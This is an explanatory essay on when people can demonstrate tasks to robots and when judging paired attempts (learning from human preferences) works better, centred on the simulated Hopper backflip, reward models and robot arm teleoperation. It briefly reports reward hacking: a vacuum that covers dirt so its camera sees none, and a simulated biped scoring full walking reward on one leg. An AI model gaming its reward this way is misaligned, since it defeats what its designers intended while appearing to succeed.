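# Why people cannot demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and when judging its attempts works instead

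## Showing a task and judging it: the argument and its conditions

People can teach a machine a task by demonstrating it. A teacher performs the task, or steers the machine through it, while a computer records the movements, and a learning algorithm then learns from the recording. People can also let the machine make its own attempts and tell it which ones are better. Engineers use both methods with robots, simulated bodies and video games. The choice between them matters when demonstration works poorly, for instance because the machine's body is unlike any person's or because no person can do the task.

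People can often judge a task they cannot perform. A spectator at a diving competition may never have dived, but she can usually tell which of two dives was better if one diver entered the water straight with little spray and the other landed half on his back. She could not say which muscles the better diver tensed, or when. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, make the same point with a sports coach, whose comments help a professional athlete although the coach cannot perform at the athlete's level. Unlike the spectator, who only picks the better dive, a coach can also explain what went wrong. The spectator would do no better than chance at choosing between two Olympic finalists, and if neither diver jumps, she has nothing to rank.

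### Policies, rewards and the two kinds of teaching

A *policy* is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. For a robot arm, the observations might be camera images and joint angles, and the action might be a set of motor commands, which the policy outputs many times a second. The policy is usually a neural network, and teaching the machine means adjusting the numbers inside that network until the machine behaves correctly.

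In *reinforcement learning*, the machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that collected more total reward. Somebody has to supply that reward, which is hard even for ordinary tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear what function. A reward that only roughly captures the task can lead to *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores high without doing what the designer wanted. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and that may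 therefore cover the dirt up. The case for demonstrations and comparisons starts from this difficulty, because an engineer with a reliable reward could run reinforcement learning directly, without asking people for either.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person performing the task, or steering the machine through it, from which the machine learns. The standard methods assume that the recording pairs every situation with the action the demonstrator took there, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. For a robot, these actions are motor commands, which a film of a gymnast does not contain. Some methods can learn from film alone, but they must handle odd camera angles and differences between the demonstrator's body and the learner's.

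*Imitation learning* means training a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as input and the demonstrator's action as output. A well-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that a small error puts the machine in a situation the demonstrator never entered, where the recordings offer no guidance, so the next error is larger. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same recordings but first looks for a reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue, under which her behaviour scores best. The algorithm then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error, and repeats both steps until the machine behaves much as she did.

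A *comparison* is a person's statement of which of two attempts by the machine is better; much of the literature uses the term "preference". The person often sees only a *clip* of each attempt, a second or two long. A *reward model* is a network trained on comparisons to predict how good a behaviour is, so that the attempts people preferred get a higher total predicted reward. These predictions then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so people judge only a small part of what the machine does and the model scores the rest.

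*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The spectator at the pool knows something about what a good dive looks like. Working out how to perform one involves a problem that researchers call credit assignment, which is identifying which of the hundreds of small movements in a dive made it good. A judge can leave this problem to the algorithm, but a demonstrator has to solve it herself, though not necessarily consciously, because she must produce roughly the right action at every instant.

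### Why a demonstration may be missing

Papers on learning from comparisons tend to mention only briefly that people find some behaviours difficult to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many degrees of freedom (independent ways to move, roughly the number of driven joints) and a very non-human shape. This example combines two obstacles that can occur separately, and there are at least three others.

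Some machines have no counterpart in the human body. The extreme case is a swarm of many small robots, where only the collective result matters. Swarms motivated *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), which observes that an expert "can hardly impersonate the swarm robot". She knows what the swarm should accomplish, but usually not what each robot should do to achieve it. *Direct Value Learning* (Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues, 2012) adds that in most cases she could not describe the individual behaviour, let alone demonstrate it. A two-armed robot of roughly human build differs less from the human body, and engineers can often handle the difference by *retargeting*, which means converting human motion into joint positions for a robot of a different shape.

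Having too few control inputs is a separate problem. Drivers handle an excavator well, even though it looks nothing like them, because two joysticks cover its few motions. A humanoid robot looks a good deal like its operator but may have thirty joints. An operator with two joysticks can move only a few of those joints at a time, so the recording shows motion that no one would want the robot to copy.

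*Teleoperation*, steering a robot from a distance, can also prevent the operator from feeling what the robot touches. An operator picking up an egg watches the gripper through a camera but feels nothing. People rely on their fingertips to notice when an object begins to slip. Without that signal, they squeeze too hard or stop to look, and the recorded demonstration includes these mistakes and pauses.

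Speed can also prevent a person from demonstrating a task. A person needs a noticeable fraction of a second to see something and respond, and in some tasks the decisive event is over by then. An engineer can slow down a simulator to give the operator time to respond, but cannot slow down gravity in a real laboratory.

Finally, the task may require a skill that nobody has. Unlike the other four obstacles, this one remains even with better equipment. An operator with a perfect copy of the robot's body, including full sensation in every finger, still would not know how to do the task.

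Some of the obstacles to demonstrating a task also make it harder to judge. A judge does not need a body like the machine's or a way to control each joint, so those problems do not affect her. Speed is less of a problem for her than for the operator because she can watch the recording in slow motion. But if she sees the same camera picture as the operator, she also lacks the information that touch would provide. When nobody has the skill to perform a task, whether anyone can tell good work from bad depends on the task.

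### Costly and infeasible

An obstacle may make demonstration *burdensome*, meaning that people can do it, but slowly, with fatigue, after long training, or not very well. Or it may make demonstration *infeasible*, meaning that no available person can do it through any available interface. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes both in consecutive sentences. It says that some tasks are too hard even for people to perform well, and that in other cases imitation learning may need a lot of good data, which is expensive to collect and prone to error. Most of this literature uses the word "difficult", which can mean either.

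The case for comparisons requires different evidence depending on whether demonstration is costly or infeasible. If demonstration is only costly, comparisons have to beat it on price and quality, and a laboratory might sensibly pay for fifty clumsy demonstrations and make do with them. If demonstration is infeasible, comparisons only have to work. Evidence that demonstration is inconvenient does not establish that it is impossible, although authors often write as if it did.

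A new glove or exoskeleton can make an infeasible demonstration possible, though still difficult or expensive, without any change in the robot or the task. A claim that people cannot demonstrate some behaviour should therefore include a date and a list of the equipment tried.

### The argument for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior" and may be unable to demonstrate it. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach the machine without spending much time on it.

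The idea is older. In the procedure that Akrour and colleagues proposed in 2011, a robot tries out a policy, an expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones, an algorithm fits an estimate of quality to her rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to find a better policy to try next. The estimate was a weighted sum. A list of numbers *u* records what fraction of its time the robot spent in each of its sensor-and-motor states, a second list *w* gives every state a weight, and the quality of the attempt is *J*(*u*) = *w* · *u*. The algorithm looks for small weights that satisfy

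*w* · *u*(better) − *w* · *u*(worse) ≥ 1

for each ranking, with a penalty for every ranking that falls short. Nothing in the calculation requires a person to act. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept the procedure and changed how the robot picks its next attempt, so that the expert would have fewer rankings to give. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, started from the observation that an expert may recognise a behaviour which she would struggle to demonstrate, and had her compare pairs of short clips instead of whole runs. (Readers who go back to the papers by Akrour's group should know that "demonstration" there means an attempt by the robot, the reverse of the usual sense.)

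For recognition to justify asking people for comparisons, four things have to hold of a task:

1. People cannot demonstrate the behaviour, or can do so only badly.
2. They can tell which of two attempts is better.
3. The machine produces attempts that differ in the respect that matters.
4. Enough judgements are affordable.

When people can demonstrate a behaviour well, comparisons look like an inefficient way to teach it. Ten seconds of a robot with twenty joints, at fifty commands a second, produce ten thousand numbers, each an example of what to do. Comparing two such runs yields a single bit, which records the better run. This ratio overstates the advantage of demonstration, because neighbouring commands resemble each other and many of them hardly matter, but the advantage is real. *APRIL* (Akrour and colleagues) draws the same contrast between inverse reinforcement learning, which starts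 from an expert's run that is better than anything the machine has yet done, and learning from rankings, which provides only a little information at a time. A teacher who can demonstrate the task with reasonable effort should therefore normally do so, unless she wants the machine to do better than she can.

The argument depends mostly on the judge's ability to tell better from worse. Leike and colleagues assume more generally that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They do not settle whether "easier" means less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They suggest an analogy with computational complexity theory, in which many problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. They also give a counterexample in which a person who does not know the answer to a yes-or-no question cannot tell whether "yes"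 was right. They argue that requiring an explanation with the answer makes evaluation easier than production again, because checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one.

But "easier" is weaker than what the argument needs. Judging may take a tenth of the effort of performing and still be beyond the judge. People also make mistakes, and some pairs have no right answer; Wirth and colleagues note that two attempts can be incomparable when several criteria pull apart, as when one diver jumps higher and the other enters more cleanly. Wilson and colleagues built error into their model of the judge. They suppose that she has some target behaviour in mind and measures each attempt by its distance *d* from that target. The probability that she prefers attempt A to attempt B is then

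P(A preferred) = Φ((*d*(B) − *d*(A)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ says how noisy she is. If the two attempts are equally far from the target, the formula gives one half, which is the spectator with her coin. As the gap grows, the probability approaches certainty. Errors of this kind are a nuisance that more comparisons can average out. A judge who reliably prefers the wrong attempt, because the thing that matters does not show in the picture, lies outside the model, and asking her more often only makes the reward model more faithful to her mistake.

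Even a perfect judge can choose only among the attempts she sees, so the machine's attempts have to vary in useful ways. Demonstration shows the learner good behaviour at once, an advantage that the case for comparisons leaves out. A machine that starts from random policies mostly twitches, and Akrour and colleagues conceded in 2011 that such first attempts are "quite uninteresting and therefore hard to rank". From a batch of random policies they picked the one with the most varied behaviour and paired it with the one that differed most from it. Later they added a bonus for behaviour unlike anything already tried. Meunier and colleagues warned that an expert who sees too narrow a sample of attempts has no chance to teach her preferences. No attempt has to be good, but one has to be slightly less bad than the other, in a way that leads towards the task. This has to hold at every stage of training,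 or a machine that has learned to stand on the springboard may not progress beyond that for a very long time.

Judging attempts can also take too much human time. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues note that a person who supplied the reward directly would have to attend to all of it. A thousand hours is twenty-five forty-hour working weeks for one behaviour. They concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude, and they used the reward model to achieve this. Akrour and colleagues, who had physical robots and a single expert in mind, had earlier set the tolerable number of rankings at a few dozen to a couple of hundred. How much judging is acceptable depends on who must do it (a passer-by or a surgeon) and, where demonstration is possible but laborious, on how much work the demonstrations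 would have taken.

Making judgements easier can make them worse, and designers face this trade-off when they choose the length of a clip. Wilson and colleagues favoured short clips because people find them manageable and need not assess a whole solution. Wirth and colleagues hold that whole attempts demand the least of a judge, who can look at the outcome, whereas someone comparing two single actions must predict where each will lead. But with whole attempts, the algorithm must work out which moment led to the judgement. Which length works better depends largely on whether the quality of a behaviour is visible throughout or only at the end. For example, a judge can learn a good deal about how a robot runs from one second of running, but little about a dive's splash from one second in the middle of the dive.

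## The simulated backflip

Researchers who argue for comparisons often point to a backflip by a simulated robot called the Hopper. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that computes how bodies move under gravity, contact and motor forces. The Hopper has one leg and no arms, and it moves in a flat plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) describes its policy as receiving eleven numbers, such as height, joint angles and speeds, and returning three, one torque for each hinge. The Hopper's usual task is to hop forwards. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

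To demonstrate this flip for ordinary imitation learning, a person would have to supply the three torques at every step. A clip of a second and a half contained 15 to 60 steps in these experiments, depending on the robot, or 10 to 40 sets of torques a second. A gymnast does not know what torques her joints produce, and her flip relies on two legs and swinging arms. An operator could control every hinge with three sliders, but at full speed she would fall several settings behind before she could react to the first.

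However, a simulator can run in slow motion, and Christiano and colleagues report no attempt to steer the Hopper by hand at any speed. The Hopper also only partly fits their description of a hard case, because it has a non-human shape but only three joints.

### From a judge's answers to a reward

The 2017 algorithm runs three processes at the same time. The first trains the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's predictions as the reward. The second cuts clips from the recorded attempts and shows them in pairs to a person, who answers that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they are equally good, or she cannot tell. The third fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far. Because the processes run at the same time, the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues therefore chose trust region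 policy optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm that copes with a changing reward and limits how far a single update can move the policy.

The policy starts out random, and the first clips show a Hopper collapsing. These clips give a judge little basis for choosing, but a Hopper that topples backwards is slightly closer to a backflip than one that topples forwards. In the robot experiments, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. Comparisons then became less frequent, falling to half the initial rate after two million simulated steps. They had to continue because an improving policy gets into situations that no earlier clip showed.

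Many pairs of clips would teach the reward model almost nothing, so the program tries to pick useful ones. Instead of one reward model, it trains three (an ensemble), each on its own random resample of the answers, and averages their predictions to get the reward. For every pair it shows, it draws about ten candidates, has each model predict the judge's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most, because her answer should be most informative there. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in their tests, picking pairs at random worked better on some tasks.

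The reward model has to produce a number for every step, but the judge never gives a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects her choices to the numbers. Write *R*(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of clip A. The predicted probability that she prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

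If the sums are 3 and 1, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings represents the chance that one beats the other. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the program shifts and rescales the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread before the policy learns from them.

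People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random one time in ten. Half of her random answers favour A, so the prediction in the example drops from 0.88 to about 0.84 (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05).

To fit the model, the program adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the actual answers:

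loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A preferred) + μ(B) log P(B preferred)].

The sum runs over all the pairs she has judged, and the program discards those she could not judge. If she chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If she called the clips equal, both are one half. In the example, a choice of A adds 0.17 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.85, so the surprising answer changes the network much more.

The allowance for random answers matters most for pairs with an obvious winner. Suppose the two sums differ by 10 and the judge presses the wrong key. Without the allowance, that answer would add 10 to the loss, and training might distort the network's predictions for many other clips to fit the mistake. With the allowance, the predicted probability of either answer never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can add more than about 3.

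The method adopted the use of short clips from Wilson and colleagues, who had tested their distance-based model of the judge only with simulated judges. The 2017 reward model was a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, that could fit whatever pattern the answers contained. The two clips in a pair also no longer had to start from the same position. A judge might see one Hopper already in the air and another lying on the ground, and paid judges had written instructions to consider only what happened within the clip.

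### Three new behaviours for an hour each

Christiano and colleagues taught three behaviours for which the simulators had no score. The Hopper learned to do backflips in sequence, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in less than an hour. In Enduro, an Atari driving game about overtaking, the machine learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to stay almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each game, although changes in the background confused it.

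The authors gave all of this feedback themselves, and they knew the algorithm and what kind of answer would help it. Their claim that non-experts can teach a machine is based on other experiments, in which they hired contractors. Because the new behaviours had no score, the evidence for them consists of videos and a few sentences of description, without a count of how often the Hopper fell.

The judge compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which come to 45 minutes of footage. To finish within the hour, the judge had to spend less than four seconds on each pair, which is plausible because the contractors took three to five. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, the Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, though the computer ran this much faster than real time. The judge therefore saw about one per cent of what the Hopper did.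 *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a lower figure, 0.1 per cent, for the method in general.

### Eight tasks with a known score

To measure how much worse the machine did when it learned from comparisons instead of a score, Christiano and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robots whose tasks already had scores. They hid the score from the learner and used it only to grade the result. The simulator normally ends an attempt when the robot falls over, and the learner could have inferred from this that falling is bad. They therefore let the attempts continue and replaced the early ending with a penalty that the learner had to discover. They also dropped the usual penalty on large torques, because a viewer cannot see torque.

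In each task a person answered 700 questions, while a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true score answered 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 answers the machine nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score in all eight tasks, though its progress was less steady. With 1,400 simulated answers it did slightly better than with the true score. The authors suspect that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high score. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task.

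The exception was the Ant, a four-legged robot that learned clearly better from human answers than from simulated ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was "standing upright" and to consider speed only after that. The official score included a similar but less useful bonus. So the Ant improved because someone had written down a better criterion, which an engineer could also have put into the reward.

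Written instructions played a large part in the other tasks too. The contractors who judged the Hopper read that its centre should move to the right and that height should break ties, which is close to a reward function. The benchmarks therefore show that people can convey a score that somebody has already defined, but the backflip is better evidence that they can convey something nobody knows how to define.

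The human results also come from a single run per task, while each curve for the simulated judge averages five runs. In reinforcement learning, two runs with the same settings can produce very different results, so repeating the experiment could have changed the human curves noticeably. An author judged two of the eight robots because time was short. The Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

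Many later papers use simulated judges because they are free and don't get tired. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated judges with human ones and found frequent disagreement on every task it examined. In one pair, the simulated judge chose the robot that was closer to its goal, although that robot was lying on its back, and the human judge chose the other. Several reward models that had worked well with simulated answers did much worse with human ones, so a method that needs few comparisons from a simulated judge may need more from a person.

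### Clips or stills, choices or scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested their method with single frames in place of clips. Performance on the robot tasks dropped sharply, and matching the earlier results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A still image of an upside-down Hopper could come from a backflip or a bad fall. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

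In another test, a program gave the reward model each clip's true total reward instead of a choice between two clips, and the model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, although an exact score contains more information than a choice. The authors attribute this to rewards varying widely in size, which makes it harder for a network to predict the amounts than to predict which is larger.

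No person gave a score in that test, so the result is not a finding about people. The authors used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They report this from experience and give no measurement of it.

### A gymnast can demonstrate a backflip, to the right robot

If a machine has a roughly human body, a person can demonstrate a backflip by doing one. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids on motion capture clips, including flips and spins, that recorded the positions of a performer's limbs. The clips contained no torques for the policy to copy, so the researchers rewarded it at every step for resembling the performer's pose at the corresponding moment, and reinforcement learning found the torques that produced that pose.

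Two further choices were critical for acrobatic skills. The training program started many attempts partway through the recorded motion, and it ended an attempt when the character fell. A learner that starts upside down in mid-air can practise the landing from the start of training. The Hopper had no such help and had to discover each stage of the flip by itself. The recording also made the reward easy to write, because the engineers only had to measure the distance between the character's pose and the recorded one.

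*OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports flips, acrobatics and breakdancing by a physical robot, the commercial humanoid Unitree G1, all under a single policy. The researchers adapted motions from existing libraries to the G1. A separate specialist policy learned each motion in simulation by trial and error, and a single larger policy then learned to imitate all the specialists. The larger policy controlled the simulated robot while it learned, and for every situation it reached, the training program recorded what the relevant specialist would have done. This avoids the usual weakness of behavioural cloning. A small additional network then learned corrections under realistic motor limits, with a penalty for braking so hard that the robot's electrical protection might shut it down.

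No one in this procedure compares two clips. Engineers in 2026 therefore use demonstrations for humanoid acrobatics, including the backflip, the behaviour that made comparisons famous. The G1 also has far more joints than the Hopper, which suggests that body shape is a greater obstacle to demonstration in this case than the number of joints. Motion capture records all the performer's joints at once, so extra joints on the robot add no work for her as long as they correspond to hers.

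Few people can demonstrate a backflip, and *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) notes that such motions remain rare in the broad collections used to train general humanoid controllers. They therefore have little influence on training, but a controller that trains further on hard motions alone may get worse at ordinary ones. Retargeting also fails when the robot's body cannot make the movement. *SONIC* (2025) reports that a controller trained on a large set of human motions retargeted to the G1 could perform an unfamiliar roundhouse kick but failed at a "zombie crawl" along the floor that exceeded the robot's range of movement.

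### One film and 365 ratings

The Hopper resembles a person much less than the G1 does. It has one leg and no arms, so retargeting cannot map a gymnast's arms and second leg onto it. Gandhi and colleagues still found a way to use a filmed demonstration. They showed a judge a fragment of the film, about 0.3 seconds long, next to the matching fragment of the Hopper's attempt, and asked her to rate their similarity from 1 to 5. They trained a network to predict her ratings from the film frames and the Hopper's movements, and used the predicted rating as the reward.

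They first tested this with a film of another Hopper, which had learned to flip from a hand-written reward. They also ran the 2017 method, and gave each method 350 answers from a person. In eight seconds, the Hopper that learned from film and ratings did two backflips and reached about 3,400 on the hand-written backflip score. The one that learned from comparisons did one backflip and reached about 2,100. A Hopper trained directly on that score did two and reached about 19,900.

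This trial was small. It used 350 comparisons, well under half as many as the original backflip took, and the table gives one result per method without showing how much repeated runs would vary. The demonstrator was also a machine with exactly the same body as the learner. That is the most favourable case for a demonstration, and a person could not have provided it.

In a second experiment, the film was a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. The Hopper learned to flip from it after 365 ratings. Gandhi and colleagues show pictures of the result but give no score. The experiment still counts against the claim that nobody can demonstrate this behaviour, because the person in the video did demonstrate it, probably without knowing about the Hopper.

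Somebody still had to judge, 365 times, how closely a one-legged machine resembled the gymnast in the film, who had two legs and two arms. Automatic methods can read a performer's pose from film, but Gandhi and colleagues point out that they depend on a pose estimator, which may not exist for a body so unlike the performer's. The human ratings took the place of the retargeting used for humanoids. The judge compared the Hopper's attempts with a backflip on a screen rather than one she imagined, as in the 2017 experiment.

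### Fewer comparisons, more somersaults

Later researchers kept the Hopper's backflip as a test and reduced the judging it needs. *PEBBLE* (2021) taught a single backflip with 50 comparisons of one-second clips, about one eighteenth of the 2017 number. It made two main changes. First, the robot explored before the judge compared any clips, with a reward for reaching positions unlike those it had already been in, so that the first clips showed a variety of movements. Second, whenever new answers changed the reward model, the program recalculated the rewards for every attempt in its memory, so the policy could learn from all of them again.

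The early exploration deals with the difficulty of ranking random attempts, a problem Akrour and colleagues had met ten years before. The authors again judged the attempts themselves and showed the backflip only in pictures and video, so 50 is best read as what an expert needs on a good run.

A double backflip is harder to teach. Kim and colleagues argue that the usual reward model cannot express it, because that model rewards each moment separately, and a single moment is not enough to tell whether the Hopper is on its first rotation or its second. Their reward model takes the preceding steps into account and also learns how much each moment weighed in the judge's decision. It replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum, Σ *w*ₜ*r*ₜ, in which the reward *r*ₜ at step *t* depends on everything up to that step and the weight *w*ₜ depends on the whole clip.

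With this model, the Hopper learned double backflips from 300 comparisons, made in three rounds of 100, and the authors also mention triple backflips. With a conventional reward model, it failed to learn the double. The authors again served as the judges. Judging a double backflip was presumably no harder than judging a single one, since the judge only had to count the flips. The conventional reward model failed because it could not represent what the judge could plainly see.

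That explanation may be too strong. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) also obtained a double backflip, and the reward models they describe are small two-layer networks, apparently with no special treatment of history. They changed how a person gives answers. Their program groups similar attempts by the Hopper and displays them all in a circular chart. The judge picks two groups, removes any clip that does not belong, and says which group is better. Each answer produces several preferences, and the double backflip took 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

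The judge could also steer the training by choosing what to compare. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If the judge only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. She also has to say that crawling forwards is better than lying still, or the reward will not lead from one stage to the next. In their simulations, final scores were on average 69 per cent higher when the judge chose groups covering the whole range from bad to good than when she answered single pairs selected by the program. However, the simulated judge used the true scores to find those groups, and a person would have to find them by eye.

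### Hard to demonstrate and hard to write a reward for

People have claimed both that humans cannot demonstrate the backflip and that engineers cannot easily write a reward for it. Christiano and colleagues made only the second claim about the backflip specifically. They said it was unclear how anyone would write a suitable reward by hand, while their remark about demonstrations concerned robots in general. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a task can have one difficulty without the other. Winning at chess has an obvious reward, but most people cannot demonstrate it at a high level. It is hard to write a formula for how well someone has folded a shirt, though anybody can demonstrate folding one.

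The backflip turned out to be possible to write down. OpenAI published a reward that team members had written in two hours:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed).

Backward spin is how fast the Hopper's upper body rotates backwards, and joint power is each hinge's torque multiplied by its speed, added up over the three hinges. The formula has no term for landing, but a Hopper lying on the ground cannot spin, so it has to get up and jump again to keep earning reward. The Hopper learned to flip from this reward, though OpenAI described the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons.

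In this experiment, comparisons took less than one hour, against two for writing the formula, and produced a backflip that the same team judged more elegant. Specialists who could read the Hopper's eleven numbers wrote the formula, and most people who can recognise a backflip could not have done so. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), by other researchers, uses the formula in place of a human judge, with a program picking whichever flip scores higher. That is convenient for experiments, but nobody would need comparisons for a task whose reward is already available in one line.

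Walking makes a better case against hand-written rewards. *PEBBLE* reports that a simulated two-legged robot could earn the maximum score under the standard benchmark's walking reward while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both. The engineers who wrote the reward had enough skill and time, but they did not foresee that a robot could satisfy the formula this way. A person watching the video notices it at once.

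### Language models as reward writers and judges

Language models can now write a reward as computer code. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes several candidate reward functions for a task, the computer trains a robot on each, and a person watches the videos and picks the best and the worst. The model then uses those choices to write new candidates. The person still makes comparisons, but now compares whole trained behaviours rather than a second or two of single attempts.

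This was tried on a simulated humanoid that was supposed to jump like a person. A simple numerical measure of jumping would have favoured a "leg-lift jump", which hardly improved in later rounds. A volunteer instead selected attempts that were still poor but moved in a promising way. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. Twenty people then compared the final result with the best from an equal number of reward functions written without feedback, and 17 preferred the human-guided version.

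Other researchers have a model do the judging. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on preference learning for robot locomotion, cites at least five works from 2024 and 2025 in which a language model, or a model that also processes images, supplies the feedback. If this works, human time no longer limits the number of comparisons, but the model must still be able to tell better attempts from worse ones. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) reports that a language model can fail at this when the two clips are hard to tell apart. Such pairs are common early in training, when every attempt is bad in much the same way.

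## Robot arms and exoskeletons with many joints

People routinely steer robot arms, so demonstrating a task with one is possible. The usual complaint is that the demonstrations are poor because the arm has more joints than the operator has controls. The research robot Fetch, for example, has a single arm with seven joints on a wheeled base. Placing its gripper takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so six joints would be enough to reach most poses. The seventh lets the elbow swing around an obstacle while the gripper stays still, just as a person can move her elbow while keeping her palm flat on a table.

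With seven sliders, one for each joint, an operator could command any movement the arm can make. But to pull the gripper straight back, she would have to turn the shoulder, elbow and wrist together at changing speeds. Engineers therefore usually let her command the gripper while a program uses inverse kinematics to calculate joint angles that put it where she wants it. *Motion Macro Programming on Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2022) describes such a system with a space mouse, a knob that the operator can push in three directions and twist in three. Many times a second, the program adds her small push or twist to the gripper's pose and computes the joint angles for the new pose. Buttons open and close the gripper.

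Most input devices have fewer axes than a space mouse. *In Time and Space* (2023) reports that the standard ones mostly have two. The operator has to control six directions of movement and the gripper, so with a two-axis joystick she must switch between at least four modes. To put a book on a shelf, she might move it forwards and sideways in one mode, raise it in another, turn it upright in a third and then return to the first. Switching takes time and concentration. It also spoils the recording as a demonstration, because the arm moves in steps and pauses between them.

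Software can make some of the switches for the user. Earlier programs that suggested a useful combination of movements reduced the number of switches but did not significantly reduce the workload that users reported. *In Time and Space* added a preview that showed the suggested combination next to the current one. Users then finished sooner, switched less and reported less workload. In *LAMS* (2025), a language model chooses what the joystick's directions should do at each stage of a task. Users completed complex tasks with fewer manual switches, preferred this to the alternatives, and had to correct the program less often as they repeated a task. How hard an arm is to steer therefore depends partly on its control software, which is improving.

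### Guiding the arm by hand

An operator who can stand next to the arm can move it by hand instead of using a joystick. In this method, called *kinesthetic teaching*, the motors support the arm's weight while she guides it through the task, and sensors record the angle of every joint. She can pull the gripper with one hand and push the elbow with the other, so all seven joints move together. For a light arm at a table, this removes most of the difficulty of controlling the joints.

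Guiding a robot arm by hand does not suit every case. The operator has to be within reach, her body may block the robot's cameras, and a heavy arm is hard to move. She may not have enough hands to guide two arms that work together. People who use an assistive arm because they cannot move their own arms cannot guide it this way.

Papers on learning from comparisons tend to treat it as established that robot arms are hard to steer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) say that arms with many degrees of freedom are often too difficult to operate manually, and cite four earlier works. They also list hand guidance as a way to give a demonstration. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) also rely on citations, but they leave out hand guidance, writing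 that to provide demonstrations "a human needs to teleoperate the robot". Participants in their own experiment complained about steering the arm with a keyboard, but they report no measurement of how far the arm strayed from the path participants intended.

### One demonstration, then fifteen comparisons

Palan and colleagues still use demonstrations, because even a clumsy one shows roughly what the person wants. Their method, DemPref, starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons to fill in the details.

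The reward in DemPref is a weighted sum of *features*, quantities that an engineer has chosen in advance. In their main task, the Fetch arm had to reach a target without hitting a block, while keeping its gripper low. The three features were the gripper's average distance from the target, its average height above the table and its average distance from the block. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a movement ξ, and *w* is a list of weights, the reward is

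*R*(ξ) = *w* · Φ(ξ).

The program has to find the three weights. At the start it treats all lists of weights up to a fixed size as equally likely. The demonstration then changes these probabilities:

P(*w* | demonstration) ∝ exp(β *w* · Φ(demonstration)).

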